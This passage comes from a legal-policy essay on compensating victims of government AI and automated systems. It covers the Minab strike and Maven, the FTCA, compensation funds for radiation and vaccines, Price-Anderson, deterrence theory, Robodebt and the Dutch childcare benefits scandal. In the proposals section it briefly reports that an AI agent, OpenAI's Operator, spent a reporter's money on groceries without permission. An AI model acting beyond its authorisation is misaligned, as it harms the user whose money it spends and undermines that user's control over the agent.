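These accounts are compatible, because people may have entered the error and Maven may have carried it into a recommendation that looked freshly checked. Just Security warns of this possibility.

The families have little recourse under American law. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from combat and claims arising abroad, and either exception would be enough to bar a suit against the government. A close precedent is *Koohi v. United States* (1992), which arose after the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the government and the companies behind Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system, and a federal appeals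 court dismissed both claims. It held that the combat exception does not require a declared war, and that the companies owed no duty of care to people against whom the military uses force. *Hencely* may have weakened the protection for companies, but families who sued Palantir would still have to overcome the holding on duty of care.

Iran says it is suing over the US attack in the United States and four European countries. Its vice president for legal affairs said that some cases had begun and others were being registered, according to the Serbian report *Iran pokrenuo pravne postupke u SAD i četiri evropske zemlje* (2026). *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, does not identify the courts. European courts will probably dismiss any suit against the United States itself. In 2012 the ICJ held that Germany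 was immune in Italian courts even for war crimes its army committed during the Second World War.

A claim between the two states would avoid these immunities. It would also be easier to prove than the hospital claim in two respects. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so their decision to fire counts as American conduct regardless of which person or program suggested the target. Proving that missiles destroyed a school also would not require usage logs.

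The dispute would be about whether the United States breached the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilian buildings and require attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets. Just Security argues that relying on data years out of date, for a fixed site whose new use was visible from space, is hard to reconcile with that duty. The United States accepts a defence of reasonable, good-faith error, and would have to show that not checking was reasonable. That defence would be much weaker if Maven or the targeting platform warned officers who then carried on. If the software should have given a warning and didn't, Iran could ask how the military had tested it, much as the hospital's families would ask about the skipped test.

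In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, as the Associated Press reports in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission's report is not binding, and the State Department does not consider it credible. According to Just Security, a war crime would be hard to prove on the facts known so far because it requires intent. However, Iran would not need to prove a crime to claim reparation, because a state owes reparation for any breach of the laws of war.

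Iran's greatest difficulty is finding a court with jurisdiction. After the United States shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran brought a case at the International Court of Justice, relying partly on a 1955 friendship treaty between the two countries. They settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The United States ended the treaty in 2019. The Geneva Conventions do not give the court jurisdiction, so without American consent Iran can only negotiate.

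A government with leverage can negotiate compensation. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, also because of outdated information about a building. The United States made what it called a voluntary payment of $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and later agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy. Iran claims to have leverage too. An Iranian official told Press TV, in *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026), that Iran's courts had issued judgments totaling that amount against the United States and that some had already been enforced. The total covers decades of grievances, and American courts have also awarded large sums against Iran.

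### Proposals for a treaty

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that national liability law is inadequate for AI because companies build, host and use models in different countries. For example, a Southeast Asian firm might build a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. Patients who received bad advice could probably sue the firm, but the American developer's liability would be unsettled. Tran looks for remedies in schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and pollution. The elements most likely to transfer to AI are no-fault liability, shared compensation funds, and rules that direct every claim to one party, such as a reactor's operator.

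Tran does not propose a particular treaty because states are competing over AI and have little wish to bind themselves. This is a serious obstacle, but the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Space Liability Convention during the Cold War. Agreement was easier then because launches were few and easy to trace, and because each superpower could expect to be a victim as well as a defendant. Uses of AI are neither few nor easy to trace, especially once a model's weights are public. The risks may also be less mutual, because a handful of countries build the most capable models and would be paying for harm everywhere else.

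Tran also doubts whether taxpayers should underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly serve the public. That objection is much weaker when the developer is a ministry, since the public body took the risk itself. A treaty limited to models that states build or commission would therefore be easier to justify, but it would also be easier to evade, because a government could leave the release to a company it does not formally control.

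The space treaty closes that gap by making states liable for private launches too. This gives governments a reason to supervise launch companies, and the United States requires them to carry insurance. Applied to AI, the same rule would make the United States liable for harm from any American company's open-weight model. A government with that liability might restrict open releases well before it had evidence that a particular model was dangerous, which would hurt researchers who depend on such models.

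In 2006 the International Law Commission adopted principles on cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Under these principles, states should make operators compensate victims promptly, without proof of fault, and require them to have insurance. States have not turned the principles into a treaty. The principles cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", so governments would first have to agree that this includes, for example, the deaths of patients in a hospital whose computers had stopped working.

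## Nuclear test victims, vaccines and compensation funds

Victims who have no claim in any court can still ask their legislature for a compensation fund. The United States has set up several. Its fund for people exposed to radiation has approved 78 percent of the claims it has decided, while its fund for people injured by emergency vaccines and drugs has approved 2 percent. Congress created the radiation fund after victims of US nuclear tests lost a lawsuit much like the one the hospital's patients would bring.

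### Allen v. United States

Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear weapons program, exploded about 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Wind carried radioactive fallout over towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. According to Monson (1985), residents sued in 1979 in *Allen v. United States* after learning how much radiation had reached them. Nearly 1,200 plaintiffs eventually joined the case, which concerned some 500 deaths and injuries.

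The residents mainly complained that officials at the site had failed to monitor the fallout properly and warn people about it. Judge Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah tried 24 claims as test cases. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), he found the government negligent and ruled for the victims in nine of the 24. He found, for example, that officials had chosen not to test local milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

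In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the Tenth Circuit relied on the discretionary function exception to reverse all nine rulings against the government. Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission to protect public health but had let it decide how, and the plaintiffs could not identify any specific procedure that staff had ignored. Judge Logan accepted that the government could probably have made better plans, but held that this did not make it liable. Because the court decided the case on the exception, it never ruled on whether fallout had caused the cancers.

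Logan's opinion offers the hospital's patients some hope. He suggested that the result might have been different with evidence that, for example, a safety officer had failed to take a radiation measurement "that had been decided upon". Skipping a planned test is similar, although under *Berkovitz*, decided a year later, the plan would have to be binding.

Judge McKay concurred only because he felt bound by *Varig*. He called the Federal Tort Claims Act largely a false promise except for "fender benders" and perhaps some medical malpractice. He thought the public should bear the cost of the injuries because the public as a whole had benefited from the tests.

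### The radiation fund

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in October 1990, 39 years after the first Nevada test, and apologized to the victims. The Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* explains that claimants do not have to prove that radiation made them ill, only that they were in a listed area during the tests, usually for at least a year, and later developed a listed cancer. Most of these cancers must have appeared at least five years after exposure, because radiation takes time to cause them.

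The rule is simple but imprecise, because it compensates people who would have developed cancer anyway and excludes people with the same cancer who lived just outside the covered area.

Claimants receive a fixed sum. Congress originally set it at $50,000 for people living downwind of the tests, $75,000 for people who took part in them and $100,000 for uranium miners. Since 2025 all three groups have received $100,000. For people downwind, that is still worth less than the original $50,000, which would be about $120,000 after adjusting for inflation. Accepting the money settles any claim against the government and its contractors.

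The fund is cheap to use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) reports that a lawyer can normally charge only 2 percent of the award, and that a claim succeeds automatically if officials do not decide it within 12 months. By August 24, 2026, the Justice Department had approved 51,994 claims for about $3.4 billion and denied 14,522, with another 41,152 awaiting a decision.

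General tax revenue pays for the fund, so it lasts only as long as Congress wants it to. In March 2024 the Senate voted 69 to 30 to expand it, though AIP, a physics organization, reported objections to the cost. The House did not pass the bill, and the fund closed to new claims that June. Congress revived it in July 2025 and extended eligibility to new groups, including people who had lived near nuclear waste in four states and people across all of New Mexico, where the world's first atomic explosion took place 80 years earlier. The fund will close again at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it, and Stone (2025) argues that such deadlines repeatedly leave survivors in uncertainty. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Moylan (2026) would extend the deadline by 15 years.

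Politics has also influenced who is eligible. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* noted that a scientific review ordered by Congress did not support enlarging the downwind area, but Congress enlarged it anyway.

### Three programs for vaccine injuries

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and the government decided to vaccinate the whole population. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress made the United States the only defendant for injuries the vaccine caused. Victims could use any legal theory available against a manufacturer, including strict liability, and the discretionary function exception did not protect the government against claims over a manufacturer's conduct. The government could then recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer.

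Officials stopped the swine flu program in December 1976, after more than 40 million vaccinations, because of a link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The expected pandemic never came. In 1978 the government agreed that people with the syndrome would have to prove only that the vaccine had caused it. About 4,000 people claimed more than $3 billion in total, and the government paid roughly $90 million.

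A similar law for AI would cover harms caused by contractors, which the Federal Tort Claims Act does not. The families in the hospital example could sue the government for a mistake at a company like Arcee, and the government could then seek repayment from the company.

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which covers routine vaccines, in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits would drive manufacturers out of the market. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that a tax of $0.75 on each dose pays for the awards. Victims bring their claims against the health secretary, and court officers called special masters decide them.

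An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If a victim's injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the victim must show a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. The award for a death is $250,000. Victims can reject the judgment and sue the manufacturer instead, but federal law bars most claims over unavoidable side effects.

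HRSA, the federal health agency that helps run the vaccine compensation program, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that half of the 26,670 claims decided since 1988 have succeeded. The rate has risen to about 85 percent for the 17 months to November 2025, according to Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025). A claim takes two to three years on average. The program has paid victims about $5.0 billion and their lawyers about $650 million, or 13 cents for every dollar that reached a victim. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more for ordinary lawsuits, although the 13 cents leaves out the salaries of the special masters and government lawyers.

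The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program covers vaccines, drugs and devices used in declared emergencies, including COVID-19 vaccines. The 2005 law that authorizes it also protects manufacturers from almost all lawsuits, except over willful misconduct. Victims must apply within a year of receiving the product. They must also show by "compelling, reliable, valid" scientific evidence that it directly caused a serious injury, unless the injury is on an official list. There is no such list for COVID-19 vaccines. Congress funds the program, which covers medical costs, some lost income and a death benefit, but not pain. Claimants cannot appeal to a court.

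By June 1, 2026, officials had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). They rejected most claims without weighing the medical evidence, since 73 percent of the denials were for late applications or missing medical records. Serious vaccine injuries are rare, so the low eligibility rate does not prove that the program turns away people whom vaccines injured.

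GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, a 2024 study by Congress's auditors, describes a program that was unprepared for a disaster. The program received 491 claims in its first decade. It had four employees when COVID-19 vaccination began, and it then received more than 13,000 claims. Decisions that included a medical review took two years on average. By June 2024 the program had paid about $6.5 million.

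### A layered pool for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act, which Weil rejects as a model for AI, raises money faster than the programs above because it spreads the cost of a large accident across the industry. Operators of large reactors must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly installments. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims if that runs out. After a major accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove fault.

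Operators have never had to pay into the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, including legal costs. Operators still have a reason to watch one another's safety, because they could have to pay for a competitor's accident.

For the government's own nuclear work, the Department of Energy indemnifies its contractors up to a similar limit, so taxpayers cover what the insurer and the other operators would otherwise pay.

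| Scheme | Who pays | What victims must show | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation fund | Taxpayers | Presence in a listed area and a listed disease | 78% of decided claims approved, $3.4 billion |
| Swine flu program | Taxpayers, who could recover from careless manufacturers | Causation, for Guillain-Barré syndrome | About $90 million paid on more than $3 billion claimed |
| Vaccine program | A tax on each dose | A listed injury, or proof of causation | 50% approved since 1988, $5.0 billion to victims |
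| Countermeasures program | Taxpayers | A listed injury, or strong proof of causation | 2% approved, $6.5 million by June 2024 |
| Price-Anderson Act | The operator's insurer, then all operators | Causation, but not fault after a major accident | About $71 million after Three Mile Island |

### Proposals for AI

The Conseil d'État and Tran have both suggested compensation funds for AI without designing one. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, which Haykel (2025) wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives more detail. It concerns AI agents such as OpenAI's Operator, which spent $31 of a reporter's money on groceries without permission. Its proposed no-fault fund would pay for listed kinds of harm, and victims would not have to work out which company in a long supply chain made the mistake.

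Haykel identifies three problems with a compensation fund for AI accidents. Nobody has enough data on these accidents to set contributions. If membership is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid subsidizing the others. And developers who know that a fund will pay may spend less on safety. He suggests starting with a narrow pilot, such as unauthorized payments by financial agents, and requiring companies to report incidents to build up data. He also favors keeping some liability. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, can pay victims and then recover the money from whoever caused the spill, much as Hauriou wanted the French state to do with careless officials.

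Haykel's proposal does not address catastrophic harm. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophes and charge each one a fee based on expert estimates of its risk. Both proposals mainly concern companies. When the developer is a federal agency, Congress can order it to join, which removes the problem of voluntary membership. But the government would then be insuring itself and might be tempted to set the fee too low.

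### A fund for the hospital example

If Congress set up a fund before any accident to cover harm from models that federal agencies publish or pay contractors to build, it would have to settle four questions.

The fund could pay anyone physically injured when criminals use a covered model to disrupt medical care, and the families of those who die. Including patients abroad would help the families in Toronto, whom the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes. At the vaccine program's rate, three deaths would cost $750,000, less than 2 percent of the hospital's $40 million repair bill. Congress could leave the repairs to the hospital's insurance or cover them up to a limit.

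The families have to connect the deaths to the attack, and the attack to the model. The fund could establish the first link with a table of deaths it presumes the attack caused. The table might include the death of a patient on a ventilator within hours of the shutdown, or of an emergency patient whose ambulance had to go elsewhere, unless the evidence showed that the patient would have died anyway.

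The link to the model is harder to prove, because the developer has no usage logs. The fund could presume the link if the attack came after the model's release, investigators found that the attackers had used AI, and independent testers showed that the published model could carry out such an attack. Like the radiation fund, it would then pay some people whose harm had another cause. As more models became capable of such attacks, the presumption would be wrong more often.

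A fund could address that uncertainty by requiring contributions from everyone who publishes a comparably capable model, including private companies. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer after their mothers took a drug that many companies made, and most could not tell whose pills were responsible. The California Supreme Court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A fund could divide the cost of an attack in a similar way, and families would not have to wait while contributors argued over their shares. The Treasury could cover any shortfall.

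As in the vaccine program, families could accept the award and give up their right to sue, or reject it and sue. They would usually give up very little against the agency, because the discretionary function exception would defeat many of their claims. A claim against a contractor that broke its instructions is worth much more since *Hencely*. The fund could take over that claim after paying the families, as the swine flu law allowed the government to do.

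A fund would also need its own investigators. In the radiation program, claimants send in medical and residence records, and nobody examines what officials did wrong. Under a similar fund, the hospital's families might receive money without learning that the agency had skipped a test. Congress could require the investigators to publish a report on the decisions that led to the release.

### Harms that a fund can and cannot cover

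Funds work best when officials can establish what happened from records. The hospital attack has a date, a list of patients and medical files. Damage to a power station's control system, or a payment that an AI agent made without permission, would leave similar records. Funds can handle even thousands of financial losses once a court has established that the software was faulty, as the Horizon schemes show.

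Lists of presumed injuries work badly when scientists dispute the cause. In 2011 and 2012 the vaccine program dismissed more than 4,300 claims, largely from families who believed vaccines had caused their children's autism. The special masters had already rejected that theory in test cases. If a teenager died by suicide after months of talking to a government chatbot, a list could not establish whether the chatbot was the cause, so somebody would have to study the individual case, as a court would.

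The US health secretary also has the power to change the vaccine table by regulation. In January 2021 the department removed shoulder injuries from the table, then reversed this under a new administration. With government-built AI, officials would be deciding which injuries to blame on the government's own model, so an independent body should keep the list of covered injuries.

Compensation funds do not suit diffuse harms, such as job losses or the effect of AI-written propaganda on an election. These harms affect millions of people slightly, and nobody can separate one model's effect from other causes.

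A catastrophe would overwhelm a fund even if the cause were obvious. The whole Price-Anderson pool would cover less than 2 percent of the $1 trillion disaster in Weil's example. The countermeasures program struggled with far smaller sums because it had too few staff to read the claims.

### Paying without deterring

The radiation fund did not make the people who ran the tests more careful. Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission 15 years before creating the fund, and taxpayers provided the money. McKay would call this fair because the public benefited from the tests. But a future agency that expects taxpayers to pay for its accidents has no financial reason to prevent them.

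A common reply is that Congress could charge the responsible agency. Shavell's formula shows that this encourages care only if the charge depends on how careful the agency is. If an agency pays a fixed contribution F to the fund, its total cost is x + F, where x is its spending on care, and that cost is lowest when x is zero. The vaccine tax has this weakness, because a manufacturer with a good safety record pays the same $0.75 as one with a bad record. If the contribution equals the expected harm, p(x)h, the agency chooses the same level of care as under no-fault liability.

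Insurers usually estimate the probability of harm from past accidents, but an agency may release only a few powerful models, and perhaps none will ever cause a disaster. An independent body could instead base the charge on the tests the agency has run. An agency that skipped a misuse test would then pay more before release, while it could still change its mind. A charge imposed after an accident would come too late to affect that decision and might fall on officials who had no part in it.

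Even a well-designed charge works only if agencies respond to costs as companies do, which is uncertain. Congress could also weaken the incentive by increasing the agency's budget each year to cover the contribution.

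## Whether damages, fines or inquiries change what governments do

Liability makes a company careful because a company that keeps losing money eventually closes. The law professor Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that governments are different because officials respond to votes, and a payment from the treasury loses them votes only if voters notice and mind. If he is right, damages could compensate the victims of a government's AI model without making the next model any safer.

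### Votes and money

Levinson gives the example of a police force that uses chokeholds. In economic theory, a chief whose force pays for the injuries will allow chokeholds only while preventing the crime is worth more than the damages. But a real chief doesn't pay the damages or receive the value of the prevented crime. Taxpayers pay, and each of them loses too little to care. The payment affects the chief only if it leads to something politicians fear, such as a newspaper story or a budget crisis. If most voters approve of chokeholds, they may be glad to pay the damages.

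Levinson's critics mostly accept that governments respond first to politics, but think lawsuits influence politics. Schwartz's *How Governments Pay* (2016) cites Myriam Gilles's argument that a damages suit publicizes misconduct, uncovers facts and fixes blame on particular officials. Judgments also use up money that politicians would like to spend on things voters want.

That pressure can lead governments to cut or avoid useful work. Chicago apparently cut back on screening for lead paint to help pay for judgments against its police. An agency short of money might cancel the training that would have prevented the next lawsuit. Serkin (2006) worries that local governments are so averse to risk that a large judgment may stop them from doing useful things, and proposes that they pay less compensation when they take property. Small public universities that publish models might react to a large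 judgment the same way.

### Who pays US judgments

The Treasury's Judgment Fund pays most judgments against the federal government. Congress created it in 1956 to avoid approving most judgments one by one, and it has no ceiling. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, an agency pays a settlement from its own budget only if the sum is $2,500 or less. If the Department of Energy lost the hospital case, the judgment would not reduce its laboratories' budgets the next year.

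Congress has made exceptions that require agencies to repay the Judgment Fund for contract disputes and, since 2002, for discrimination against their employees and retaliation against whistleblowers. Congress could add harm from AI models to that list. In 1983, Peter Schuck proposed that agencies pay for all their torts and that each agency pass the cost down to the smallest unit able to prevent the harm.

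Schwartz's study of police forces shows how such a charge can fail. She asked 140 cities, counties and states how they pay for lawsuits against their police, and 100 answered, including 62 of the 70 with the largest forces. Half of the 100 forces contributed in some way, including 36 of the 62 largest, although many scholars had assumed that the police pay nothing.

However, the contributions often cost the police nothing. In many places the city gives the force a sum for lawsuits, takes back whatever is left over and covers any overrun from general funds, so the force saves no money by being sued less. Schwartz concludes that lawsuits have no financial effect on at least 60 percent of the largest forces. Schuck's reform would therefore work only if an agency kept the money it saved and paid for its own overruns.

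Lawsuits have a stronger effect on small police forces that buy insurance. The insurer of nearly all local governments in Idaho told the state's 44 counties that it would cut their coverage from $3 million to $1 million unless their jails met eight requirements, such as always having two officers on duty. All but eight counties complied, and those eight seem to have lacked the staff or buildings to do so. Insurers have also demanded that towns dismiss police chiefs. Maywood, California, disbanded its 60-member force in 2010 after losing its insurance, and the county sheriff took over.

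Insurers demand changes before the next accident, when a careless AI developer can still prevent it. But the US government does not buy insurance against its torts, so nobody outside the government makes such demands of the Department of Energy. Lawmakers could make a public university or a state-owned company insure its AI releases, though insurers would be as short of accident data as a compensation fund.

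Schwartz could not establish that financial pressure makes police departments behave better. Departments differ in too many ways, few keep good data on the use of force, and the ones with good data count different things. A department that makes it easy to complain will look worse than one that turns people away. Arnold Ventures' *The cost of police misconduct litigation* describes a later paper in which she was still setting out a research agenda on the question.

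### Why officials seldom pay

Personal liability would make the people who make the decisions pay damages, but in the United States they almost never do. Federal employees are immune from ordinary tort claims. People can still sue some officials for violating their constitutional rights, but under a rule called qualified immunity, courts dismiss the claim unless earlier rulings had clearly established the right. When claims succeed, employers pay nearly all of the money. In *Police Indemnification*, Schwartz (2014) found that officers in 81 forces paid 0.02 percent of the more than $735 million that plaintiffs won over six years. In *The Myth of Personal Liability*, James Pfander, Alexander Reinert and Schwartz (2020) found that the government paid more than 99 percent of the money in ten years of successful constitutional claims against federal prison staff.

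Protecting officials from personal liability can also benefit the public. Without it, a program manager could lose a house over a model that goes badly but would get no share of the benefit from one that turns out well. That manager would block releases that the public should want. The Swiss and Chinese rules avoid this problem by making employees repay the state only for deliberate or grossly negligent conduct, so a manager who merely misjudged how many tests to run would owe nothing.

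### Robodebt

Two scandals, one Australian and one Dutch, show how governments behave when an automated system harms people on a large scale. Both systems did so through false debts, and neither was a frontier model. Each government could switch its system off at any time.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the system took the person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the next six months and truthfully reported no income. The system would attribute A$500 of income to every fortnight, and the student would have to explain the difference or, if they could not find old payslips, owe a debt.

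According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The judge referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

Officials knew about both problems with the scheme before it began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the later public inquiry, describes legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. It also describes an internal analysis from the same year, in which just over 95 percent of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff worked out by hand. Officials still went ahead with the scheme, and the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

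Several institutions then had a chance to stop the scheme:

- **The press** reported wrong debts from late 2016. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix its administration, but kept the averaging.
- **The Commonwealth Ombudsman**, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined it that year and concluded in April that it was consistent with the law. Officials had misled his office. The scheme resumed.
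- **A tribunal** that reviews welfare decisions ruled against averaging many times. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department did not take the cases to a higher level, where it might have suffered a public defeat.
- **The courts** became involved in 2019, when legal aid lawyers brought test cases for individual recipients. The government then had to find out whether it could defend the scheme.

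In September 2019 Australia's Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, advised that the government could not rely on income averaging alone to establish welfare debts under the Robodebt scheme. The government stopped doing so in November, about a week before the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* credits the court's ruling with ending the scheme, but the dates suggest that the prospect of losing in court was enough to end it. Damages played little part, since victims filed their class action in the month the scheme stopped.

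The class action settled for A$112 million on top of full refunds, and a judge approved the deal in June 2021. According to the judgment summary in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge thought the negligence claims were weak because he doubted that the government owed the recipients a duty of care. The same doubt could weaken claims by people injured by a government's AI. The recipients had a good claim for unjust enrichment, since the government had taken their money without a legal basis, but the hospital's patients would have no such claim. The judge also saw little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

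That evidence emerged only after the government lost the 2022 election and its successor set up a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel testimony. In 2023 the commission reported dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. Victims used the evidence it uncovered to challenge their settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the first sum. The court approved the new settlement in June 2026 and let the victims add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care whether they were. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to SBS. Those who want an individual assessment will start to be paid in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

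Ramakrishnan's point that lawsuits deter by exposing internal decisions needs some qualification here. The first lawsuit settled before a trial could expose much, and the second became valuable only because of an inquiry.

Robodebt also complicates Levinson's theory, because it began with officials under pressure to find budget savings that ministers wanted to announce. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives the expected savings as A$4.7 billion, the actual savings as A$406 million and the cost as A$971 million. Officials evidently respond to budget figures when ministers care about them. The compensation didn't have that effect because it arrived up to a decade later, in the budget of a government run by the other party.

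Some rules have changed since the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that the government has carried out those on budget proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission also called for a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still asking for stronger regulation of such decisions (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

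### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefits to parents in advance and settles the account later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Parents under investigation often lost their payments while they waited. If they could not produce a document, or had not paid their full share of the childcare bill, the office could demand a whole year's benefit back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros.

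The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The model did not cause all of this harm. The all-or-nothing repayment rule predated it, and many families came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childminding agency. A court would struggle to decide how much of one family's ruin was due to the risk score.

The warnings began years before anything changed. In 2014 the tax office stopped payments to several hundred families who used one agency in Eindhoven, and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up their cases. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticized the office's treatment of these families and recommended compensation, which the office did not pay at the time. Parents who went to court lost because the judges read the law as the tax office did. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until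 October 2019 and later apologized.

Pressure from journalists and members of parliament led the Dutch government to act. From 2018, the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published leaked documents, and the legislators Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept demanding answers. The junior finance minister resigned in December 2019, and the tax office stopped using the model in 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee published a report called *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the whole cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021.

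The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of data on nationality. Four months later it fined the office another €3.7 million for a secret blacklist of some 270,000 suspected fraudsters. Both practices had already stopped. The fines also went from one part of the state to another, and came to roughly a thousandth of the cost of redress or less. The government set aside about €500 million for victims in 2020 and now expects to spend more than ten times as much.

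Voters largely did not punish the governing parties after the cabinet resigned. In the election two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first with one more seat than before, and the same four parties formed the next government. The victims were a small minority, many of them immigrants. If officials respond to votes, a cabinet's resignation ought to be the strongest deterrent available, but Levinson's account implies that politicians will be careful about a harm only if voters punish them for it.

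The scandal led to reforms, including a public register of government algorithms and a unit at the data protection authority to coordinate their supervision, but not every other agency checked its own systems as a result. The office that pays student grants used a risk score until 2023, when journalists reported that it mostly picked out students with a migration background. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to repay them.

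### Court orders

A court stopped another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), before anyone had proved an injury. SyRI combined data from many agencies to find residents of poor neighbourhoods who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

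The claimants did not need to show who had suffered a loss or whose carelessness had caused it, and secrecy counted against the state, whereas in a damages claim it usually protects the developer. But the order was not completely effective. In 2022 the journalists' group Lighthouse Reports found that officials had kept using a reduced version of the system.

Sovereign immunity is a smaller obstacle to court orders than to damages. In 1976 the US Congress waived federal immunity for suits that seek something other than money. Courts have since often halted roads and dams until an agency finished the environmental study that the law required. They could also halt the release of a model, but only if a binding rule required the missing test, as under *Berkovitz*. The person suing must also face a harm that is close and definite. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court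 ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance could not sue, because their injury was not "certainly impending". A hospital that feared an attack by unknown criminals using an unreleased model would probably lose for the same reason. Dutch law, by contrast, lets non-profit groups sue in the public interest.

The evidence that court supervision changes conduct is better than the evidence that damages do. Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to sue police forces with a pattern of unlawful conduct, and many of these cases end in an agreement that a court enforces. Zachary Powell, Michele Meitl and John Worrall (2017), in *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation*, found that such agreements may reduce civil rights lawsuits by 23 to 36 percent. Li Sian Goh (2020), in *Going Local*, found 29 percent fewer police killings where the court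 had appointed a monitor. The number of forces is small, and all were under unusual scrutiny, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

### Fines, audits and inquiries

The EU's AI Act, like the EU's data protection law, lets each member state decide how far regulators may fine its public bodies. Austria, for instance, exempts its public authorities from data protection fines. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Act does not exempt public developers. But this power covers only developers that supply a model in the course of a commercial activity. If an agency gives its weights away, the same condition would probably protect it from the Product Liability Directive.

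British regulators have come to doubt that large fines suit the public sector. After the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published the names of its entire workforce in 2023, the Information Commissioner fined it £750,000 and said that a comparable private body would have paid £5.6 million. The commissioner reasoned, much as Levinson does, that a fine on a public body takes money from the people it serves rather than from shareholders or directors.

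Auditors can act while a system is still running. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that government bodies were using and found that six failed basic requirements, such as checks for bias or control over who could change the data. But oversight bodies depend on the information they can get. The Australian Ombudsman approved Robodebt because officials had withheld the instructions behind the 2014 legal advice. The royal commission therefore recommended a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman and wider powers for the Ombudsman to demand information.

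Public inquiries are better than any other tool at establishing what happened, but they come last. The Robodebt commission began work nearly three years after the scheme ended, and only because the government had changed. The Horizon inquiry began more than 20 years after the software reached Post Office branches. An inquiry may deter officials who expect to still be employed when it reports, but a government can always decline to set one up.

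### Prosecuting officials

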